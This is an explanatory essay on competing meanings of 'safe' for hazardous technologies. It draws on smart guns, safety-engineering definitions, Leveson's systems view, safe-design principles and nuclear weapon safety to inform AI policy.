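# What "safe" means for a dangerous technology: reliable controlled use or minimal hazard, and what firearms and other products suggest for AI policy

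## Two meanings of "safe"

A smart gun, or personalised gun, is a firearm with a built-in lock that lets only authorised users fire it. The Colorado company Biofire makes a 9mm smart gun that recognises authorised users by fingerprint and face. The owner can register up to five people, and the price started at $1,499, according to Popular Science's *Startup claims biometric scanning can make a ‘secure’ gun*. The first customers received theirs in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024).

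Suppose the lock works perfectly. The pistol's owner may well call it safe because neither a toddler nor a burglar who finds it can fire it. A neighbour may answer that it is still a loaded pistol, and that the one person able to fire it could be suicidal or violent. They agree on every fact about the pistol but mean different things by "safe", and each is right by their own definition. People who argue about weapon systems, chemicals and artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree in the same way, usually without noticing.

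### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A loaded pistol is the same hazard in a locked cabinet as in a bedside drawer, but the risk is higher in the drawer. Inherent safety means removing or reducing the hazard itself, for example by replacing a toxic solvent with water. A lock or a training course only contains the hazard.

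The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". What counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society, so the definition includes a judgement. The guide also advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where possible, because readers take it as a promise of no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Reliability is a narrower idea. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines it as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. Someone has to specify what "as required" means. If a pistol is required to fire when someone pulls the trigger, a very reliable pistol nearly always does, and its reliability is the same whether the bullet hits a paper target or a person. High reliability therefore doesn't make a thing safe, as the engineer Nancy Leveson has argued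 about engineered systems in general.

An accident is harm that the user did not intend. Misuse is harm that the user did intend, or any use outside what the maker or the law allows. A hunter who trips and shoots a companion has had an accident, and a robber who shoots a shopkeeper has misused the gun. A child who fires a parent's pistol in play fits both definitions, and the arithmetic below counts such cases as accidents so that no injury counts twice. ISO/IEC also expects designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. It lists children, elderly people and people with disabilities as examples of users to consider, but not robbers, whose behaviour is also predictable.

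### The two accounts

On the minimal-hazard account, a technology is safe to the extent that it can do little harm, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. One argument for this account is that people who are shot are no better off because the shooter was authorised. The account also requires very little trust in users. A pistol owner's health or temper may worsen over the life of the gun, but a less hazardous product would still limit the harm the owner could do. ISO/IEC applies similar reasoning when it ranks inherently safe design above guards and instructions, because guards fail or people bypass them, and users ignore instructions.

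But some products have to be hazardous to do their job. *Technologies of Violence*, a *Texas Law Review* article on innovation in gun safety, points out that a table saw has to be sharp to cut wood. A pistol that cannot wound anyone would be perfectly safe by this definition, but people who want a pistol would not buy it.

On the controlled-use account, a technology is safe if it does what its authorised user commands and nothing else. The authorised user is whoever is entitled to command it, such as a gun's owner or an army. The best argument for this account is that it judges a device by what its designer can control. A scalpel whose blade snaps off in a patient is defective, whereas a sound scalpel used by a murderer is not, and calling both unsafe would obscure that difference. This account leaves it to the law to decide who may own a scalpel and what they may do with it.

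On this account, a safe device must always work when an authorized user commands it to, and must never work otherwise. A pistol that jams while its owner is under attack fails the first requirement. A pistol that fires when dropped fails the second, as does one that a burglar can fire.

A lock meant to ensure that a gun never fires when it shouldn't can make it less certain that the gun always fires when it should. At a workshop in the early 2000s, recorded in the National Academies' *Owner-Authorized Handguns*, Charles Moose, then police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland, said that he and his peers would keep their existing weapons unless they were convinced that a smart gun was absolutely reliable every time. He admitted that he did not lock up his own gun at night because he feared the lock would slow him down. Paul Blackman, of the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA),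 told the workshop that Smith & Wesson had introduced a grip safety for revolvers a century earlier, but buyers disabled it and the company gradually dropped it. Blackman was arguing against government mandates and offered no failure rates. Moose's doubts are harder to dismiss, because he supported the research and thought smart guns would do the most good in homes with children.

Even a device that meets both demands can cause accidents. When a man fires at a shape in his hallway and hits his son, the pistol has fired as he intended. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an essay on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want), applies this to AI used as a tool. It argues that a table saw is safe if and only if its operator uses it safely, which is usually fine because the ways to get hurt are pretty obvious. But powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems too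 complicated for people to reason through, and the operator is likely to miss the dangers in those problems too. If that is right, an AI's perfect obedience protects people less as the tasks get harder.

### Safety with guns and safety from guns

David Yamane, a sociologist at Wake Forest University, draws a distinction close to these two accounts in the American gun debate. Erin Marlow, introducing his book *Gun Curious* (2024) for the university, describes him as both a liberal social scientist and a later-in-life gun owner. In *Safety WITH Guns vs Safety FROM Guns* (2020), a post on his blog Gun Culture 2.0, Yamane observed that both sides say they want gun safety. Pro-gun organisations promote safety *with* guns by teaching people to handle and store them properly, while gun-control organisations promote safety *from* guns. The latter see a gun only as a risk factor for injury or death,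 so they consider it safest to have none.

Yamane's example of the first kind is hunter education. Hunting accidents spiked after the Second World War as new hunters took up the sport, the NRA created a training programme, and accidents declined. He gives no figures, and accidents would probably have declined somewhat anyway as the newcomers gained experience. In *Light Over Heat 7* (2022) he added the NRA's certification of range safety officers and the firearms industry's Project ChildSafe. His examples of the second kind were public-health research on guns as risk factors and campaign groups such as Guns Down America.

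Storage rules fall between the two meanings. Keeping guns unloaded and storing the ammunition elsewhere accepts that people will own guns but makes them harder to reach. Yamane, in a later post on Gun Culture 2.0, called this a "WITH-ish and FROM-ish" position. Such a compromise can fail to satisfy either side. A reader who had worked on a safe-storage bill in New Mexico commented under the 2022 post that the bill had just failed, with rural legislators and gun owners on the "with" side and urban Democrats from high-crime districts on the "from" side. They disagreed about children: the rural side said that minors routinely used guns on farms and while hunting alone, while the urban side thought any unsupervised minor with a gun was a serious risk. This is one participant's account of one bill, but it shows how the two ideas can conflict over a measure that both sides might have supported.

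Yamane's labels come from inside gun culture, and some of his readers objected to them. One pointed out that two gun-control groups, Everytown and Brady, run safety programmes of their own, and rated them far above the NRA's programme for children. Yamane replied that he had yet to see studies of whether they work. He conceded to another reader that the education pro-gun groups offer does not directly address intentional shootings. Safety *with* guns is limited in this way because good handling prevents accidents but does not stop a skilled handler from shooting someone on purpose.

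### Crawford's four levels

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, wanted a scale for any technology, AI included. He proposed one in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*:

| Level | How safe | Usual rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So dangerous that no one can use it safely | Generally banned | The most harmful drugs and chemicals; arguably the worst pathogens and weapons of war |
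| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals only | Running a power plant, flying an airliner |
| 3 | Safe unless the user is reckless or malicious | Open to most people, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs |
| 4 | So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it | No special measures | Many household goods; anything allowed on an aeroplane |

Level 4 is the extreme form of the minimal-hazard account. At levels 2 and 3, safety depends on the user, so the controlled-use account can still apply.

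Crawford adds several caveats. There may be more than four levels, or a continuous spectrum. "Safe" means acceptably safe by a society's standards. Safety depends on the laws and customs around a technology as well as the technology itself, so the same object can sit at different levels in different countries. Accidents and deliberate misuse may need separate scales. Weapons are a special case because their designers mean them to do harm, though he thinks knives, and arguably guns, have more than one purpose. The caveat about separate scales matters most for the smart pistol, because a perfect lock moves it towards level 4 if only accidents count, but leaves it at level 3 at best if we consider what a malicious owner could do.

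For AI, Crawford's level 1 is the view of people who expect even the most carefully designed system to take over the world and want development stopped. At level 2, a few companies would control the technology and sell access online, which in 2023 seemed to him to be the position of OpenAI and other leading developers. At level 3, the main worry is a terrorist or a mad scientist. He would like level 4 but doubts that the technology alone can reach it, and thinks the world's defences would have to improve instead. He imagines one person calling AI safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls, and another calling it dangerous because a malicious actor could do great harm with it; both are correct if AI is at level 2 or 3.

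### A sum

A short formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *N* be the number of items in use, *a* the injuries per item each year from accidents, *m* the injuries per item each year from misuse, and *P* the injuries that the items prevent, for instance when a gun deters an attacker. Then

expected harm = *N* × (*a* + *m*) − *P*

All the figures that follow are invented. A million items cause 100 injuries a year, 10 accidental and 90 deliberate. A perfect safety catch would prevent the accidents, leaving 90 injuries. Halving the number of items would leave 50, if the items removed were as dangerous as the rest. So far, reducing the number of items prevents far more injuries than improving them.

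Now suppose that the million items also prevent 200 injuries a year, and that half as many would prevent 100.

| | Injuries caused | Injuries prevented | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Perfect safety catch | 90 | 200 | −110 |
| Half the items | 50 | 100 | −50 |

A lower number is better, so the ranking has reversed. The catch is now the best option, and halving the items is worse than doing nothing. The two policies tie when the million items prevent exactly 80 injuries a year, and halving is better if they prevent fewer.

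The terms also affect one another. Philip Cook, a professor of public policy at Duke University, warned the National Academies workshop that safer handguns might lead more people to own one, though he leaned towards the view that safer guns would mean fewer deaths. Tom Diaz of the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, compared smart guns to filter-tip cigarettes, which in his view kept people smoking. (The Violence Policy Center's *"Smart" Guns* takes no position on the technology but calls for a realistic assessment of what it can achieve.) Some twenty years later Daniel Webster, who studies gun violence at Johns Hopkins University, raised the same question about Biofire's pistol in Popular Science, asking how many people who brought one home would otherwise have no gun. None of the three had measured a rise in ownership. In the invented case, a rise of one ninth in the number of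 items, about 111,000 more, brings the injuries caused back up to 100, where they stood before the catch. If the extra items prevent no injuries, they cancel the catch's entire benefit. If they prevent injuries at the same rate as the others, they prevent about 22 a year, and net harm falls further, to about −122.

An unreliable catch lowers *P*. If the catch sticks in one defensive use out of twenty, and *P* falls in proportion, the original million items prevent 190 injuries instead of 200, and net harm returns to −100, its value without the catch. A lock that recognises its owner can also do more than a catch. Cook's main concern was guns that pass from legal owners to dangerous people. If stolen items accounted for 20 of the 90 deliberate injuries, a lock that thieves could not defeat would reduce those injuries to 70.

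Better data could settle the size of each term, but not which terms belong under the word "safety". The owner who calls the smart pistol safe is counting *a* and the part of *m* that comes from thieves. The neighbour counts all of *m*, including whatever the owner might do, and multiplies by *N*. People also dispute whether *P* belongs in the sum. *Technologies of Violence* reports fundamental disagreement about whether, and how, the capacity for violence enhances safety, since the features that make a gun deadly in the wrong hands are the ones people want for self-defence. Crawford treats a technology's value as something to trade off against its safety, which would make at least some of *P* a matter of value rather than safety, while a gun owner who bought a pistol to protect a family would say that *P* is what safety means.

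## How philosophers and safety engineers define safety

### Acceptable risk

Many modern definitions of safety resemble one that the American scientist William Lowrance gave in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). He wrote that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Lowrance wanted to separate measuring a risk from judging whether people should put up with it. Measuring a risk is scientific work, in which someone counts injuries and estimates probabilities, but whether to accept it is a moral and political decision that measurement alone cannot settle.

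ISO/IEC's definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", has the same two parts. The 1999 edition of its guide used the phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk", as did the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the US Supreme Court similarly held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Some writers on aviation have defined safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents, but hardly anything, even staying at home, is safe by that standard.

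It remains unclear whose judgement counts. ISO/IEC refers to the values of society, but in practice an agency, a company or a court usually decides. The case of the DC-10 airliner shows the trouble with leaving it to an agency. In 1972 a DC-10's cargo door came open over Windsor, Ontario, and only a very skilful crew got the plane down. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) recounts that investigators from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), among others, recommended changes to the design, while the manufacturer blamed a baggage handler. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reports that when an interviewer later asked the head of the FAA how he could still consider the door safe, he replied, apparently in earnest, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

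If "acceptable" means that the responsible authority has accepted the risk, he was right. That is a good reason to read Lowrance's word as "deserving acceptance", so that officials can be wrong about what is safe. Engineers cannot settle alone which risks deserve acceptance either. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call such questions "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term, because scientists can inform the answers but the questions are partly moral and political.

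The people who accept a risk may not be the ones who bear it. Roadside cable barriers reduce total harm because they save many car occupants, but they endanger motorcyclists, who are fewer. A pistol's owner chooses its risks and gets its benefits, while a neighbour is exposed to the risks without choosing them or benefiting. The US Department of Defense once defined safety partly as preventing damage "consistent with mission requirements", which leaves much of the decision about how much risk to accept to whoever sets the mission.

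The smart pistol's owner and the neighbour could both adopt Lowrance's definition and still disagree about which harms to count.

### Risk and uncertainty

Risk analysts usually put a number on risk by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

Measuring risk as expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, became common practice after a 1975 study of reactor accidents led by the American engineer Norman Rasmussen. The main argument for it is that actual harm tends to come close to expected harm over many independent events, so choosing the lowest expected harm each time should minimise the total. The argument is weaker for rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people has the same expected harm as the certain death of ten, but few people would call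 the two equally safe. The formula also needs a common scale for severity, and nobody has shown how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety is more than the opposite of expected harm, so calculating expected harm is not enough to tell how safe something is. They considered four possible dimensions of safety: harm, probability, epistemic uncertainty (doubt about whether the estimates are right) and control. They based their definition on the first three.

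In a hypothetical example, one gun lock has failed ten times in a million tests, a rate of 1 in 100,000. The maker of a new lock calculates a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 but has tested the lock only a thousand times, without a failure. Those thousand tests are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 330, so a cautious buyer could reasonably call the old lock safer despite its higher estimated rate.

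Möller (2005) concluded in *Analysing Safety* that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. The best available concept is an "intersubjective" one, roughly what well-informed people can agree on. If so, Lowrance's two jobs are harder to separate than he hoped, because deciding how much weight to give to doubt is already part of estimating how safe the lock is.

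Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, applied the same idea to engineering using an imaginary ship. Analysts calculate that the ship will almost certainly not sink, and that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

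A statistician might say the analysts should have included this doubt in their calculation. Suppose they put the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that their method is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times their estimate, and the lifeboats look much better value. But the whole result depends on the 1%, which is hard to estimate. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for its own possible errors. He seems right about new designs with no track record, but for old ones the history of failed predictions gives at least a rough figure.

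Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied to Möller, Hansson and Peterson in the 2009 paper *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk*. If risk means expected harm, safety is more than low risk. But some researchers, including Aven, define risk as the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Under that definition, low risk and high safety are the same thing. The disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides want uncertainty to count. It still matters to anyone who reads "1 in 200,000" on a data sheet and needs to know whether the figure accounts for what the maker doesn't know.

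### Is control part of safety?

Möller, Hansson and Peterson leave control out of their definition of safety, although it is the dimension that matters most to the controlled-use account. They define a person as having more control over a risk when that person's actions more reliably change how likely or severe the harm is. Control often improves safety, for instance when a pilot can switch off a faulty autopilot. But if one nuclear power plant runs almost automatically and another depends on frequent decisions by badly trained staff, the automatic plant is safer, although people have less control over it. It may be safer even if the other plant's staff are excellent, because a machine can make some adjustments faster than any person can. The philosophers leave control out because it affects safety by making harm more or less likely, and their definition already includes probability.

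The crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 in March 2015 supports them. The co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft responded to an authorised pilot's commands, and the reinforced cockpit door kept everyone else out, as designed. That control made the passengers less safe. A defender of the controlled-use account could reply that the airline had authorised him to fly to Düsseldorf, not to crash, so his command was unauthorised even though he was an authorised pilot. That is a fair reply, but it implies that the aircraft was unsafe because it could not detect which commands exceeded his authority, and few machines can.

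Control matters more when nobody knows the probabilities. A "dead man's handle" stops a train if the driver lets go, and a railway can check that the handle works without knowing how often drivers fall asleep. Control is therefore useful evidence of safety, but it isn't a separate dimension of safety, because the handle still works by making a crash less likely.

Who has control may also matter. Suppose a stranger points a loaded pistol at a woman, and he is exactly as likely to kill her as a loose roof tile is on another day. If both estimates are equally certain, then by the three-part definition she is equally safe in both cases. Many people would disagree, because in the first case her life depends on what the stranger decides. Möller has argued that features such as whether people take a risk voluntarily affect how acceptable the risk is, not how large it is, and he could treat the stranger's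 power the same way. But Lowrance defined safety as acceptable risk, so by his definition the stranger's power can make the woman less safe.

A definition of safety also has to settle which harms to include. Möller imagines comparing car and air travel when some one-car crashes are suicides, and thinks it would be wrong to count those against the safety of driving. That seems right for a driver who dies alone, but not for the Germanwings passengers, who would surely have wanted a pilot's suicide included in the safety record of flying. Excluding deaths by suicide therefore makes more sense for people who choose to die than for the people they kill, and even excluding those who choose to die is debatable when the product makes suicide easier.

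### Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient

Engineers often treat reliability as a stand-in for safety. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her simplest example is in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), a column in Communications of the ACM. Someone in the middle of a large desert points a gun away from themselves and fires. With nobody nearby, the gun is both reliable and safe. If the same person fires it in a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is no longer safe. Nobody could learn this by testing the gun, because the difference is where the person fires it.

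The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 illustrates the same point within a single machine. Investigators inferred the most probable cause, which *Engineering a Safer World* recounts. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced spurious signals. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal, but in the specification given to the programmers, such signals meant that the lander had touched down. The software therefore shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

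Leveson takes a similar case from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer. The programmers of a computer that ran a chemical reactor in England had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

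Reliability isn't necessary for safety either, because engineers can design an unreliable machine to fail harmlessly. A lift that stops whenever a sensor malfunctions is unreliable, but it doesn't drop anyone. People can also be unreliable and safe. *Engineering a Safer World* mentions operators who prevented accidents by ignoring their instructions, and operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant whose training led them into an accident. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. For example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it can do more damage when it does because it bursts at a higher pressure.

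One could blame all this on bad specifications. If the lander's specification had included "do not switch off the engines above the surface", a reliable lander would have been a safe one, at least in this respect. Leveson would largely agree, since she traces nearly all the software accidents she has studied to flawed requirements. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, she quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who admitted in 1996 that he had been wrong to expect mathematical proofs of software to solve the problem, because most failures came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. But a complete specification would have to cover everything the machine might encounter. Leveson notes that the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. She concludes that safety is a property of a whole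 system, not of its parts, and some AI researchers have since applied this argument to AI models.

One of her claims goes further than her evidence. She writes that in 40 years she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and that almost every system involved had a risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen. This is a serious warning about such assessments, but it can't show how often they are wrong, because accident reports leave out every system that had an assessment and no accident.

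### What Leveson means by control

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, which may sound like the controlled-use account, and one of her military examples does fit that account. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. He didn't know that the software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. No component failed, but the aircraft did something its authorised user had not commanded.

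Leveson's idea of control is much wider than a user's command, however. It includes locks, backup systems, maintenance procedures, government regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and people's self-interest. She adds that the word does not imply a rigid chain of command. Each level of a system, from lawmakers down to the machine, limits what the level below may do and needs reports back on whether the limits are working. The user is also subject to control. A law that stops a violent man from buying a pistol is part of the control system, even though the pistol would have worked exactly as he intended.

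Dulac and colleagues illustrate this with the water supply of Walkerton, Ontario, where contamination made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The failure was in reporting rather than in any command given to the water system. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water. Private laboratories took over the work, but the rules did not require them to report bacteria to the responsible ministries, so officials could no longer see what was happening.

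Leveson's approach also explains accidents that happen even though a device does what its user directs. A controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the situation, and according to Leveson's column, the most common cause of unsafe control is that this model is wrong. For example, a man who shoots at a shape in his hallway and hits his son has full control of the pistol but is mistaken about the target.

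If law, culture and self-interest all count as control, an investigator can say after any accident that control was inadequate, and it is hard to imagine a case that would prove the investigator wrong. This broad concept of control is most useful before an accident, when designers who apply it must write down what must never happen and who is responsible for preventing it.

### Four principles of safe design

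If safety depends on so much besides the device, its designer can't be responsible for all of it. Hansson uses bridges to ask how far a designer's responsibility extends. Everyone holds the engineers responsible if a bridge collapses. But people also fall while climbing on bridges, throw things at the traffic below and jump off to kill themselves, and bridge engineers have not traditionally been held responsible for most of that. One argument for a wider duty is that designers can often fix problems that later users practically cannot. An argument against it is that nobody can foresee every misuse. Together these arguments suggest that designers are responsible for the misuses they can foresee and reduce at reasonable cost, though Hansson leaves the question open.

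He then lists four principles that many fields of engineering share:

- Inherently safe design uses, for example, fireproof materials instead of flammable ones.
- Safety factors add spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load that engineers expect.
- Negative feedback shuts a system down when a device fails or the operator loses control, as the dead man's handle does.
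- Multiple independent barriers give protection when one of them fails. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments, but its lifeboats could hold only about half the people on board.

Spare strength and extra barriers are best understood as protection against what engineers don't know. If engineers knew every load and weakness exactly, they could build with much smaller margins. This supports the view that a definition of safety should account for uncertainty.

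The principle of barriers is also open to dispute. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also fail together, as when an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off newly fitted plugs in each one. Hansson asks for independent barriers, so these cases don't refute him, but they show that independence is hard to achieve in practice.

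Kletz made the strongest case for the first principle. After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, he argued that the industry should keep smaller amounts of dangerous material instead of adding more equipment to contain it. He put this in the title of a lecture, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. He also advised choosing safer substances, using dangerous ones under milder conditions and keeping plants simple.

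The Bhopal disaster of 1984 illustrates Kletz's point. Methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in India, and *Engineering a Safer World* gives conservative estimates of 2,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries. The plant's owner and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes. Kletz pointed out that the chemical was an intermediate, not a raw material or the product, and that storing it was convenient but not necessary. With little or none in storage, the worker's mistake could not have killed thousands.

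### The order of preference, and hazards that are the point

ISO/IEC's preference for safe design over guards and instructions is one version of a common ranking in safety engineering. The version in the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, has five steps for designers to try in order. The examples below do not come from the standard.

| Step | Workshop using a toxic solvent | Pistol |
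|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Clean with water instead | Do without the pistol |
| Change the design to reduce the risk | Use a milder solvent | Use a less powerful cartridge |
| Add protective devices | Enclose the tank | Fit a lock |
| Add warning devices | Install a vapour alarm | Show whether the gun is loaded |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Train staff and issue gloves | Train the owner in handling and storage |

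One reason for the order is that guards and users can fail, and another is cost. According to Leveson, in the earliest phases of a project designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety. If they find a hazard later, they usually have to add protective equipment, which tends to cost more and work less well.

The order works well for the workshop, because the owner wants clean parts and would gladly do without the poison. For the pistol, the first step removes the product and the second weakens what the buyer is paying for. Someone who holds the minimal-hazard account may still apply the first step literally and conclude that fewer people should have pistols, while someone who holds the controlled-use account will start at the third step, with the lock.

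The top of the order can still be useful if engineers ask what purpose the hazard serves. A person who buys a pistol to feel secure at night wants to stop an intruder. A stronger door or an alarm might do that for some buyers, but it might not for someone who lives an hour from the nearest police station. Engineers can compare how well the alternatives work, but whether a buyer should have to accept the second-best one is another of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions.

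Even a product that has to be dangerous usually has some hazards that serve no purpose. Designers can try to stop a pistol from leaving lead dust at shooting ranges or firing when dropped, without making it a worse weapon. Sometimes they can also make the necessary hazard more selective. For example, a good insecticide is far more poisonous to insects than to people. A bullet can't be selective in this way because it wounds an attacker and a child by the same means, and a smart gun restricts only who can fire it.

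The military standard excludes intended harm by defining a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A missile that destroys its target is therefore not a mishap, and the five steps apply only to what goes wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* similarly defines an accident as an "unplanned and unacceptable loss". Engineers who use these definitions can work on weapons without first settling whether the weapons should exist, and in effect they adopt the controlled-use account. But whether a loss is unplanned depends on whose plans count. A man who opens fire in a mall has planned the deaths, but the mall's owners and the police have not, and they would still consider the mall unsafe.

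Safety and reliability can conflict even when safety is defined to exclude intended harm. *Engineering a Safer World* observes that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating accidentally is not to build it, and that the most effective protections short of that also make the bomb less likely to detonate when it is supposed to.

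## How nuclear weapons and firearms are designed to be safe

### Always and never

American nuclear weapon designers call this conflict the "always/never rule". According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it, and never in any other circumstances. The rule expresses the controlled-use account as an engineering requirement, with the President as the authorised user.

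The two halves of the rule conflict. In an example with invented figures, a switch in the firing circuit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by accident and the same chance of sticking open when the crew wants it closed. If designers wire two such switches in a row, so that both must close, the chance of an accident falls to 1 in a million, provided the switches fail independently. But the chance that at least one sticks open rises to about 2 in 1,000. Wiring them side by side, so that either is enough, has the opposite effect. Better switches reduce both risks, but each extra switch in the row still makes the bomb slightly less likely to work.

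Until the late 1950s, designers could avoid most of this problem. In many early bombs, the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, came in a removable capsule that the crew inserted during the flight. If the bomber crashed before then, the bomb's conventional explosive might go off, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), by Alton Donnell of Sandia National Laboratories, calls such weapons inherently safe until assembled. Sandia is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon.

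The capsules exposed workers to radiation, and nobody could insert one into a missile in flight. The military also wanted weapons that were ready for immediate use, so designers began sealing the fissile material inside the bomb during manufacture. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 Sandia study, however, described safety under these conditions as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

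### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, fell out.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 Sandia review of what happened to the first bomb:

1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, and this pulled out the bomb's arming pin. The pin needed a sideways pull, which should have made accidental removal unlikely, but it was on a lanyard so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit.
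2. A cable came free as the bomb fell, and a generator began to supply it with power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not detonate because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". The lanyard was meant to help the crew arm the bomb when ordered, but in the crash it removed a safeguard. A programme to get rid of the lanyards was already under way.

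The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. The 1987 review states that this bomb's conventional explosive detonated, but the Pentagon's official summary says there was no explosion.

Parker Jones, a Sandia safety expert who later reviewed the accident, counted four safeguards on these bombs. Lauren Bateman, in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, reports that he found two did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall, leaving only one low-voltage switch. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer says some people could say the bomb had worked as designed, and others that all but one switch had operated. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more worrying because the film also mentions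 about 30 incidents in which switches of this kind had moved to "armed" by accident.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Donnell concludes from Goldsboro that a sensor that only detects falling cannot distinguish a bomb that a crew drops on purpose from one that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft, because both go through almost the same motions.

An accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana in 1964 also showed designers that they needed an approach that didn't depend on predicting each accident. A bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, and parts of all five weapons burned. Raymond Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, another Sandia paper, that the designers had not planned for extreme cold and intense heat in the same accident. Crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968),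 which scattered radioactive material over wide areas, made the need for such an approach more urgent. The approach Sandia developed has three principles.

**Isolation** means putting the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, whether from lightning, a power line or the weapon's own damaged wiring. Authorised use requires a way through the barrier, so designers add heavy-duty switches called stronglinks, which stay locked until they receive the right signal.

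**Incompatibility** means choosing a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A stronglink opens only for one pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern locks it. A modern weapon has two stronglinks. The pattern for one is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other opens when sensors detect signs of the expected flight path, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

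**Inoperability** covers accidents severe enough to break the barrier. Designers include a weaklink, a part the weapon needs to detonate, and make it fail early under heat or shock. In a fire, the weaklink fails before the barrier does, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way. Wolfgang compares this to an ice cream bar melting before a steel padlock softens.

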